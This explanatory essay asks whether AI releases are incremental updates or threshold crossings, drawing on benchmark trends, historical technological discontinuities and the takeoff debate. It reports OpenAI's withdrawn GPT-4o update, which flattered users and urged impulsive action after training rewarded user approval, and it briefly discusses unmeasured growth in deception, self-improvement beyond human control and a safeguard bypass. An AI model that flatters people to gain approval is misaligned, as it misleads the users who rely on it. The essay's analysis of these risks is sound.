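# AI progress as software updates or as threshold crossings

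## Two descriptions of AI progress and how to tell them apart

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) release new versions of their systems every few months, and people describe the improvement in two ways. On the update view, AI improves in steady increments with each release, as other software does. On the threshold view, AI's abilities broaden and repeatedly pass points where qualitatively new things become possible. A school or regulator that expects increments can adjust a little each year, but if it expects thresholds, it has to check whether each new model changes its work.

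### The basic terms

A model is a program that learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules that someone wrote down. Most of the models in the news are large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly from text and produce text, including computer code. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

A release makes a model available to users under a name, and that name can cover several things. In August 2025 the American company OpenAI put GPT-5 into its chatbot ChatGPT. GPT-5 was a combination of models, as Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* explained. The system answers easy questions quickly and gives harder ones to a reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines agents as language models connected to tools and run in a loop. The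 model chooses an action, such as running a program, reads the result and chooses again, until the task is done.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A single benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum, because a better model can't score much higher. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI's model o3 reached 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and that o4-mini reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single score for each model, so that old and new models can be compared on one scale even if they never took the same test.

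The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, expresses a model's ability as a task length. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and find the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of one hour means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It does not mean that the model works for an hour or that it can reliably complete hour-long tasks.

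### The update view

After GPT-5's release, several commentators compared it to a new phone. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, guessed that for users of the free version it would feel like buying a new iPhone after a few years, better in many ways but "still just an iPhone". TechTalks' *OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) quoted the AI researcher Yannic Kilcher, who called the moment the "Samsung Galaxy era of LLMs". The media scholar Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, equated the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from the iPhone 15 (or, to be charitable, the iPhone 12) to the iPhone 16, and found no radical new capabilities. The technology analyst Evans (2025) saw a continuation of "steady, incremental model improvement" and blamed the disappointment on the number 5 in the name and on how OpenAI's staff had talked beforehand.

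The analogy with operating systems is weaker than the one with phones. In June 2025 CNN quoted the analyst Leo Gebbie, who thought AI's advances were becoming "more incremental and harder to label", but most of the article contrasted AI models with operating systems. AI models change faster than Android and iOS, which get one major update a year. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, described the models as unpredictable and hard to measure because they are so general. A small change to a model can shift its behaviour in ways its makers did not plan, which most people don't expect of a software update.

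People who call progress incremental also disagree about where it is going. Karpf took GPT-5 as a sign that AI was nearing the top of an S-curve, in which slow growth turns fast and then levels off. But Epoch AI puts GPT-5's 50% time horizon on METR's measure at 25 times GPT-4's, compared with a 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and finds both gains consistent with the longer trend. METR's tasks lean towards software, so this does not refute what Karpf noticed as a chatbot user, but it is evidence against a general slowdown at that time.

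Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, describe AI progress as a series of updates but don't describe it as slowing down. In September 2026 they reported setting groups of agents to work on open problems in optimisation and physical science, and getting back more candidate results than they could check. They write of models' measured progress that "the trend is steady rather than sudden, so institutions can plan for it." They cite a time horizon that has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months for recent models. At the faster pace, the horizon grows 64-fold in two years without any sudden jump. Calling progress "incremental" or "like a phone upgrade" therefore describes the shape of the curve and doesn't imply that progress is slow.

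### The threshold view

OpenAI has held both views. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, the company recalled that it used to picture the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people can) as a "discontinuous moment", when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. By 2025, it saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

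Others describe threshold crossings, though usually several smaller ones. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Wildeford counts GPT-3 as a shock because it was the first in its line to be useful, GPT-4 because it passed a bar exam and could help programmers, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 because they did much better on expert-level questions. He calls the rest incremental updates. The o3 model complicates his account because it shocked people in a demonstration in December 2024, but its actual rollout felt slow and underwhelming. The programmer Simon Willison describes inflection points in what he can use models for. Some theorists base their case for crossings on human evolution, in which modest changes to an ape's brain preceded farming and science.

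A stronger form of the view is the hypothesis that AI systems could improve themselves in feedback loops and accelerate beyond human control. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares this with the rival hypothesis that AI will spread and settle as electricity did, and finds signals for both. Performance still follows the money and computing power used in training, which favours continuity, but large models have also generalised across tasks in surprising ways, which favours a rupture.

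### Four things a crossing can mean

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, asked what OpenAI's word "continuous" was supposed to mean. The same question applies to "threshold". Someone who says that a new model crossed one may be making any of four claims:

- The underlying ability jumped. This is a discontinuity, a one-off jump above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived at once.
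- The rate of improvement changed, and stayed changed.
- A test score jumped, whatever happened to the ability behind it.
- Steady ability passed a fixed mark that matters to someone.

A hypothetical office illustrates the difference between the two descriptions. Its clerks take five minutes to enter an invoice by hand. A model with a new release every six months can enter it instead, but a clerk then spends two minutes checking each entry and another ten undoing and redoing each wrong one. If the model gets a share *p* of the invoices right, the average invoice takes 2 + 10(1 − *p*) minutes of a clerk's time, which is less than five minutes only when *p* is above 70%.

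| Release | Steady case: invoices right | Steady case: minutes per invoice | Discontinuity at release 4: invoices right | Change of rate from release 4: invoices right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 6.4 | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 62% | 5.8 | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 68% | 5.2 | 80% | 74% |
| 5 | 74% | 4.6 | 86% | 86% |
| 6 | 80% | 4.0 | 92% | 98% |

In the steady case, every release adds six points, so ability rises at a constant rate without jumping. The score doesn't jump either if the test marks each invoice separately. But the sensible office gives the model no invoices through release 4 and all of them from release 5 on. A clerk there who says release 5 crossed a threshold and an engineer who sees another six-point update on the test would both be reporting honestly.

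The last two columns show what the stronger claims would look like. In the discontinuity column, release 4 gains 18 points instead of the expected six, and then the old pace resumes. The extra 12 points would have taken a year at the earlier rate, so this is a one-year discontinuity. In the change-of-rate column, the gain doubles to 12 points per release and stays there. A pure score jump has no separate column because it could happen in the steady case. If the test counted only whole batches of invoices completed without an error, its results could rise sharply while the figures in the steady column stayed the same.

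The office could have worked out its 70% mark before release 1, using the time it loses to each mistake. This matters because anyone can draw a line after the event and announce that a model has crossed it. The mark is also specific to that office. A firm that loses 25 minutes to each mistake needs 88%, and on the same steady curve it would wait until release 8.

The two views can be compatible if a threshold can be a point that gradual progress passes. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI denied that there would be one large discontinuity, but not that smooth progress could pass important points. In a later post on AI progress, it named one such point, systems capable of recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and asked whether the whole field should slow down as it gets close.

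### What each view predicts

The two views differ most clearly on how much warning society gets. On the update view, harms appear first in a small form, which gives society time to respond. OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing models step by step. If abilities jump, serious harms may appear without smaller ones before them. Makrehchi proposes a test in which continuity holds if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, and discontinuity becomes more likely if events overwhelm them within months.

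Passed marks fall in between, because people get warning of them only if someone measures the remaining distance. Suppose the mark is a time horizon of eight hours, a working day, and the current model stands at one hour. Three doublings remain. They would take 21 months at the seven-month pace that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite for the period since 2019, or a year at the recent four-month pace. The commentator Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, made this point against OpenAI, arguing that people who wait for visible effects before they respond to an exponential will respond too late. He grants that the curve is smooth but rejects the comfort that OpenAI drew from it.

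OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to his view. In 2025 it associated "outsized caution" with the discontinuous world, citing its decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse. An essay on OpenAI's site from September 2026 still describes consistent returns to computing power, but it calls for "extreme caution" and says the company will withhold further scaling as needed. Once regular progress has gone far enough, it can require as much care as sudden progress.

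The purpose of testing each release depends on how AI progresses. If progress is continuous, today's model is a good guide to the next one, and developers can learn from testing it how to make the next one safe. But OpenAI described such lessons as "useful but not definitive" for future systems. If abilities jump, a clean result on the current model is weak evidence about its successor, which needs its own test. If progress is smooth but crosses a threshold that matters, every release near the threshold needs a test, because the curve doesn't show where the threshold lies.

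Recent scores give everyone a reason to retest newer models on tasks that older ones failed. Gusev and Bernal Neira report results on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22%, while the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53% and 65%. The benchmark's team measured the two lower scores and the developers reported the two higher ones, so the gap may somewhat overstate the newer models' advantage. It is still wide enough that a failure by Opus 4.8 is poor evidence about what Astra can do. The scores alone don't show whether the improvement followed a trend or came as a leap.

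The update view implies that extending the trend line should predict the next model's performance. Makrehchi's first test is whether simple scaling models, which predict performance from computing power and data, continue to work. If they failed abruptly across many domains, that would favour a rupture. When a threshold matters, forecasters have to predict both the score and its effect. In the invoice example, anyone could have predicted release 5's 74% after three releases, but only someone who had worked out the costs of mistakes could have predicted that 74% would change the office. Real ability is also less even than in the example. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that the same model can beat experts at one task and fail at a neighbouring one. A good forecast of average performance may therefore be a bad forecast for the one task that an employer or regulator cares about.

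The order of the tests matters when judging a particular advance. The first step is to look at earlier technologies and human evolution for a rough idea of how often steady growth breaks into a jump. The second is to choose a fair predecessor for the new model, since comparing it with last month's model and with one from two years ago can lead to opposite conclusions. The next step is to check for a discontinuity or a change of rate, and then whether any jump is in the skill or only in the score. Even if these checks reveal nothing, the model may have crossed a threshold. The next checks are therefore whether it has reached the point where people start working differently, and then whether it has reached any capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that developers or regulators define in advance as triggers for extra safeguards. Effects on work and the economy come last because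 they take the longest to appear.

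## What earlier technologies and human evolution suggest

People who study older technologies have argued for decades about whether progress comes in small steps or sudden breaks, and they know how their cases turned out. Human evolution is a single case and hard to interpret, but many people who expect AI to cross thresholds put more weight on it than on the history of machines.

### Breaks that change which skills count

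In a 1986 study of the cement, airline and minicomputer industries, the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson found long periods of small improvements, interrupted by occasional breakthroughs that unsettled the whole industry. AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, compares this pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the theory in biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

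Tushman and Anderson use a looser definition of "discontinuity" than a jump measured in years. Theirs can be a new class of product, a fundamental improvement to an existing one, or a new way of making one. They sorted discontinuities by their effect on established firms' skills. Competence-enhancing discontinuities build on what those firms already know, while competence-destroying ones require skills they lack. Newcomers tended to start the competence-destroying discontinuities, which made an industry more turbulent. Established firms tended to start the competence-enhancing ones, and turbulence fell.

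*From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares two abrupt changes in the search for anticancer drugs. It argues that an established company's research depends on whether it can get access to the new skills, as well as on the loss of its old ones.

On this theory, the same AI release can be a break for one user and an update for another. A model that drafts code faster may leave a programmer's judgement as valuable as before. If a later model's code no longer needs checking, the programmer's skill at checking it loses its value to employers, even if the later model improved no more than the earlier one did. The theory is less useful on the day of a release, because nobody can tell whose skills have lost their value until people have worked with the model for a while.

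### Old technology in a new use

Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, used the same biology to explain how both descriptions could be right. He sees the critical event as "speciation", when people apply an existing technology in a new field. The technology need not change much during the move. But different qualities matter in the new field, which may also have more money behind it, so a new form can develop there. Sometimes that form spreads to other fields and replaces the older technology.

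His main case is wireless communication. The dates below are from Maclaurin, in *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*.

- **1887.** Heinrich Hertz sent and detected wireless signals in his laboratory. He was testing a theory of electromagnetism, so he only needed waves that he could measure across a room.
- **1896.** Guglielmo Marconi received a message over two miles. The physics was Hertz's, but the use was now telegraphy, and what counted was distance. Ships, which no cable could reach, were obvious customers.
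- **1907.** Lee de Forest applied for a patent on the triode, a vacuum tube that can amplify a weak signal.
- **1915.** The American Telephone and Telegraph Company sent speech by wireless from Virginia to the Eiffel Tower. A telegraph needs only a signal that goes on and off, whereas a telephone has to carry a voice clearly.
- **1920.** Regular broadcasts began for people with vacuum-tube sets at home.

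Broadcasting fits Levinthal's argument best, since it is roughly wireless telephony with one speaker and thousands of listeners. Anyone could overhear a wireless call, which was a nuisance for telephony but essential to broadcasting. The triode fits less well because it was a real technical advance, and Maclaurin credits it with revolutionising radio. Levinthal's account explains why a small step can have large effects, without showing that all large effects begin that way.

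*A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* presents a mathematical model in which people repeatedly choose between an old and a new technology, both of which improve by increments. Each technology is worth more to a user when others use it too. As a result, there are two stable states, with nearly everyone using either the old technology or the new one, and shifts between them are sudden. The time before a shift depends partly on how fast the technologies improve, and the better technology may never win. Adoption graphs, such as those for cars replacing horses, can therefore look abrupt even if the machines got better gradually.

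Language-model agents look like speciation in Levinthal's sense, because developers took an existing kind of model and put it to a different use. A benchmark that tests the model without its tools could miss the change entirely.

### Measuring a jump in years

None of this says how often to expect a jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, tried to find out by collecting historical trends and measuring every departure from them. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation, which amounts to this:

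size of the discontinuity in years = (observed gain − gain expected at the earlier rate) ÷ earlier rate

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and records had been rising by two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The trend would have put the record at 610 by now, so the machine is 190 units above it. At two units a year, that is a 95-year discontinuity.

Many trends grow by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount, and for these the researchers measure progress in doublings. If a record had been doubling every ten years and then rose eightfold in five, those three doublings would represent 30 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 25 years. Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, a century without progress followed by a century's worth in one day counts as a discontinuity of zero.

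AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives results for 38 trends. It reports discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and calls those of a hundred years or more large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the researchers judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new point a real surprise.

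| | More than 10 years | Of these, at least 100 years | Robust, more than 10 years | Robust, at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 14 in the last column came from ten events, because one event can break several trends. On average, about one new data point in 70 was a large and robust discontinuity, but these points accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend.

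The first nuclear weapons produced one of the clearest jumps in technological progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) rates explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years this figure had risen from 0.5 to 2. In 1945 it reached about 4,500, a jump AI Impacts equates to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The physics was new, the United States had spent an enormous sum, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to run.

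The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped for a different reason in 1919, when Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight. They took about 16 hours in a modified bomber, at roughly four times the average speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a 351-year discontinuity in how fast a military load could cross the ocean. But Grace points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already do about 30 miles an hour, the speed that the best liners averaged in 1909. If it had been able to cross, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. It could fly only a few hundred feet, though, and an Atlantic crossing took about 1,600 miles. The 1919 jump therefore combined 16 years of gains in aeroplane speed, which could not affect the record until aeroplanes had the range to cross.

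Someone who had tracked the range and speed of aeroplanes separately might have predicted the jump. Grace thinks the same is true of the intercontinental missile, which in 1957 raised the record for ocean-crossing speed again, by about 500 years' worth of progress. A missile needs a very high speed to travel that far without power, so the first one to cross an ocean had to be far faster than any aeroplane. In both cases, steady progress reached a threshold in range and produced a discontinuity in crossing speed.

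### Chosen cases and chosen measures

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions for trends to study, partly by asking on social media and offering a bounty, and preferred those that looked likely to contain a jump and had usable data. Of the trends it studied, 32% had at least one large and robust discontinuity. Because the selection favored trends likely to contain jumps, the group treats this figure as something like an upper limit for technology in general. However, it covered some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

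A separate attempt, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumed that a third of them would survive closer study, which would leave four in 50, or 8%. Someone who replied thought even this might be too high. The two figures don't count quite the same things, but the gap between them suggests how much the choice of cases matters.

The choice of measure matters at least as much. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a 2,085-year discontinuity in the time it took to send a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Someone who measured the delivery time of long reports would have found no progress.

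The researchers also have to decide what shape the earlier trend had. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ships had been growing exponentially, this was a discontinuity of around 400 years. Grace notes that warships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up towards infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years. With Grace's rounded figures for explosives, the jump to nuclear weapons comes to about 5,600 years on an exponential trend and about three million on a straight line. Both are large, but a size in years is incomplete without the curve it assumes.

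The *Great Eastern* also shows that a big discontinuity need not be important. Its owners never filled its holds, it lost money for years, and no larger ship was built for about four decades. But some famous inventions barely show up as discontinuities in the data. AI Impacts found no abrupt change in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived. The clearest effect of the printing press was faster growth in the number of books produced, which went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43.

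Sharp changes in the rate of progress often coincide with discontinuities. Grace counted 15 trends with such a change, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a discontinuity is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a lucky outlier.

The two AI trends in the collection, computer chess and image recognition, had no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress. The image-recognition result is weak evidence that progress is smooth. AlexNet, the neural network that became famous in a 2012 image-labelling contest, was a few years ahead of the trend, and the trend itself was only two years old. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is sensible for bridges and ships, but it would exclude a three-year jump in AI, which would matter a lot to an employer who had planned around last year's models.

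The history therefore supports expecting any given release to be an incremental improvement, though not very confidently. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing reason to expect large jumps from AI more than from other technologies, and called the question open. The group has since raised its estimate of how common jumps are in general, with Grace writing in 2020 that they were more common than she had thought, though "still not that common".

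### Brains that grew gradually

The best-known reason for treating intelligence as a special case is that human beings exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and answer the title question with "Probably."

The argument for threshold crossings starts with nuclear fission. In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on how many new neutrons each old one leads to on average. At an average of 0.99, a million neutrons dwindle to 43 after a thousand rounds, while at 1.01 they grow to about 21 billion. The individual collisions are the same in both cases, but adding a little uranium has moved the average smoothly from just below one to just above it.

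Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened to our ancestors. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and no special module for engineering. It is three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring, and it got that way by small steps. Yet humans have been to the moon, while chimpanzees build only simple tools. They argue that if gradual growth opened such a gap once, it could do so again in AI, even when graphs of AI's abilities look smooth.

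They acknowledge that they don't know what the decisive change was. It might have been language, abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to become good enough before any of them made a difference. Since nobody knows what the threshold was, nobody can tell how far a current model is from it. They also accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the beginning.

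Brain size is a poor guide in any case. GPT-2, released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later, which is about 1,200 times as many. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 equals between five and six such increases. The models became far more useful, but if one such increase were enough by itself to open a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans, that should have happened several times already.

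### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, answered the argument from evolution in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued for what he called a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expected enormous change, but through a series of systems that were each only slightly better than the last.

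He replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing where they lived, not for being useful, and science helped them neither survive nor reproduce. Evolution doesn't favor a trait because it will benefit distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, whereas much of the benefit of shared knowledge goes to the group. An ability that isn't selected for may stay low for a long time, even if a simple change would improve it greatly, and then rise sharply as a side effect of something else. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find the simple improvements as they go along, and usefulness should rise more smoothly than it did in our ancestors.

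AI Impacts' data give Christiano's argument some support. Sixteen of its trends tracked a product feature that is good to have but isn't the main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Six other trends tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and these averaged 0.3. But six trends are not many, and several of the feature trends overlap, because a single tall building can break more than one height record.

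Direct effort seems to make jumps rarer, but it does not rule them out. Shipping lines competed openly to cross the Atlantic fastest, yet the record still jumped when aeroplanes, developed outside that contest, made the crossing. Christiano himself regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the pattern in which a slightly worse version comes first and has nearly as much effect.

Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point in a 2021 exchange with Christiano, which they published as a transcript. He agreed that the curve should look somewhat different when people are selecting for general ability, but he thought Christiano had concluded far too much from this. He argued that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, yet the brains it shaped for chipping flint and outwitting rivals could also design a nuclear plant. Some small change in design must therefore bring a very wide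 range of abilities. In his words, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side." He thought this would be true whatever evolution had been selecting for.

He also denied that a system with 95% of the technology should have even 10% of the effect. He noted that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly at all, rather than flying 80% slower. This is a good example of a threshold, but the later history of flight supports Christiano's view. The first machine that could fly was of little practical use, and it took another 16 years of improvement before an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic.

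The disagreement is about why humans became so much more capable than other animals. AI Impacts doubts that vastly better individual brains were the cause and suggests that it may have been group intelligence, through innovations such as language. Pope similarly argues, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that the jump came when humans began to pass on what they had learned, since for most of evolution each generation's learning was lost when it died. In his view, the sudden gain had a cause peculiar to evolution, so it is weak evidence about how AI will develop.

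But passing on knowledge may itself have a steep threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first bad copy comes, on average, with the tenth learner. At 95% it comes with the twentieth, and at 99% with the hundredth. A small improvement in copying therefore lets a group keep far more of what its members discover, even if someone had been breeding apes for culture all along. If this is what happened, Yudkowsky is right that a small change can bring a very large gain. It doesn't follow that AI developers would reach such a point without warning, because a breeder who measured copying accuracy in every generation would see it rise from 90% to 95%.

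AI may have a weakness like the one Pope describes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding models back, and that something might "click" once developers fix this. This is a guess, but it is more specific than the comparison with apes, and researchers can test models' memory directly as it improves.

Christiano's argument seems the better guide to abilities that developers measure and work on from one release to the next. On his view, a sudden leap in programming ability would be surprising because several companies have been competing to improve it for years. The argument is much less reassuring about abilities that nobody was trying to improve. Skill at persuasion or deception could grow as a by-product of training for something else, much as the ability to do physics came from brains that evolved for other purposes. If nobody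 had measured the skill before, there would be no earlier trend to show whether it had jumped or risen steadily.

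## Comparing a release with the right predecessor

Anyone who thinks of releases as software updates will compare a new model with the version just before it, because an update replaces that version. This comparison makes sense only to the extent that a release is like an update.

### Where a release resembles a software update

AI releases most resemble software updates in how companies sell and deliver them. Releases have version numbers, and sometimes the main news is a lower price. ITPro's *We need to stop caring about AI model releases* says the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked markets with a model that had no outstanding new feature but cost less. Prices can also rise quietly. According to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 splits text into more tokens, the small pieces Anthropic charges for, so the same work costs more.

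Testing and delivery also resemble those of ordinary software updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates in a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. For each update, staff test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. If the model looks promising, they give it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compare their reactions with those of people using the current version. If something goes wrong after the full release, OpenAI can restore the old version.

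OpenAI had to do this in April 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer, thought the company's explanation read like a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug".

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A programmer can usually trace an ordinary bug to some lines of code, but nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of data and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Developers choose the signals and how much each one counts, and the model learns whatever behaviour scores well.

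The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could go wrong. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 75% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.0 to 6.75. If its weight falls to 70%, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.8, so a small adjustment to the training reverses which answer the model learns to give.

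In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they seemed to weaken the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The usual tests didn't catch the model's flattery. The model did well on OpenAI's own evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about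 a day. OpenAI had to replace the whole model because there was no separate line of code for flattery that it could delete.

OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The fault was in the model's manner rather than its ability, so the update was not a threshold crossing. But the version number stayed the same, which is a good reason not to infer the size of a change from it.

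A model release also affects more kinds of work than most software updates do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores for operating a computer, controlling simulated robots, doing office work, reading charts and answering expert questions. Nobody would expect a spreadsheet update to change performance on all of these. So a user who tests a new model on a single familiar task may miss most of what has changed.

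Even withdrawals can have a different cause. Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the US government forced Anthropic to make Claude Fable 5 unavailable three days after its June 2026 release because someone had found a way around its safeguards. The model worked well enough, but the concern was what people might get it to do. Anthropic later restored access.

### The launch of GPT-5

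OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people expected GPT-5 about a year later. Krietzberg recounts in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* that the company instead released several models with other names, including GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. When GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "major upgrade" and a significant step towards AGI. At another point he called it "very A.G.I.-like".

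At the GPT-5 press briefing, an OpenAI researcher typed two paragraphs and got a seemingly working web application in less than a minute. OpenAI also reported fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in its own tests. But xAI's Grok 4 kept a significant lead on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5 could take in only 400,000 tokens of text at once, compared with a million for GPT-4.1.

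John Licato, an AI researcher at the University of South Florida, had hoped for much better video processing or some integration with hardware. "This is GPT-4.2," he told Krietzberg. He still expected it to be better than its predecessors, and he thought science normally worked this way, with minor changes piling up until someone calls the result a major release. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said the improvements were slowing down.

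Newton, Kilcher, Karpf and others then compared GPT-5 with phones. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Cal Newport cited a reviewer's remark that GPT-5 was hard to complain about, and thought people say the same kind of thing about an iPhone 16. He also noted that more than 4,000 users had signed a petition within days asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. They were roughly one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, so the petition is weak evidence of what most people preferred, but it does show that a model with better scores can be worse for some of its users.

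Newport's main argument was that the disappointment came from a change in how companies improved their models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much, he wrote, because OpenAI made the models larger and gave them more text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Some time after GPT-4, this began to bring diminishing returns. From about autumn 2024, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He expected post-training to keep improving benchmark results without the large practical leaps of earlier years, and asked whether AI might stay about as good as it was for a while.

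### Two points or twenty-four

GPT-4 is GPT-5's predecessor by name, but many newer models had come out by the time GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on this scale. GPT-5 was therefore 24.2 points above GPT-4, but only 2.0 points above o3-pro, the previous record holder.

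Eleven models set records between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Two pairs were same-day releases, and the table shows only the higher-scoring model from each.

| Released | Record holder | ECI | Gain on the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 125.8 | – |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 126.9 | 1.0 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 127.6 | 0.7 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 128.8 | 1.2 |
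| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 142.7 | 6.2 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 144.9 | 2.2 |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 147.1 | 2.2 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro (OpenAI) | 148.0 | 0.9 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-5's gain was ordinary, since five of the nine earlier gains were smaller. More than half of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came with OpenAI's first reasoning models in September and December 2024. Comparing GPT-5 directly with GPT-4 therefore credits it with progress that had already reached the public in o1.

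The two comparisons look less contradictory as annual rates. A gain of 24.2 points in 29 months is about 10 points a year, and a gain of 2.0 points in the 58 days since o3-pro is nearly 13 points a year. The second rate is much less reliable, because a one-point error in the measured gain would change it by six points a year, compared with less than half a point a year for the first.

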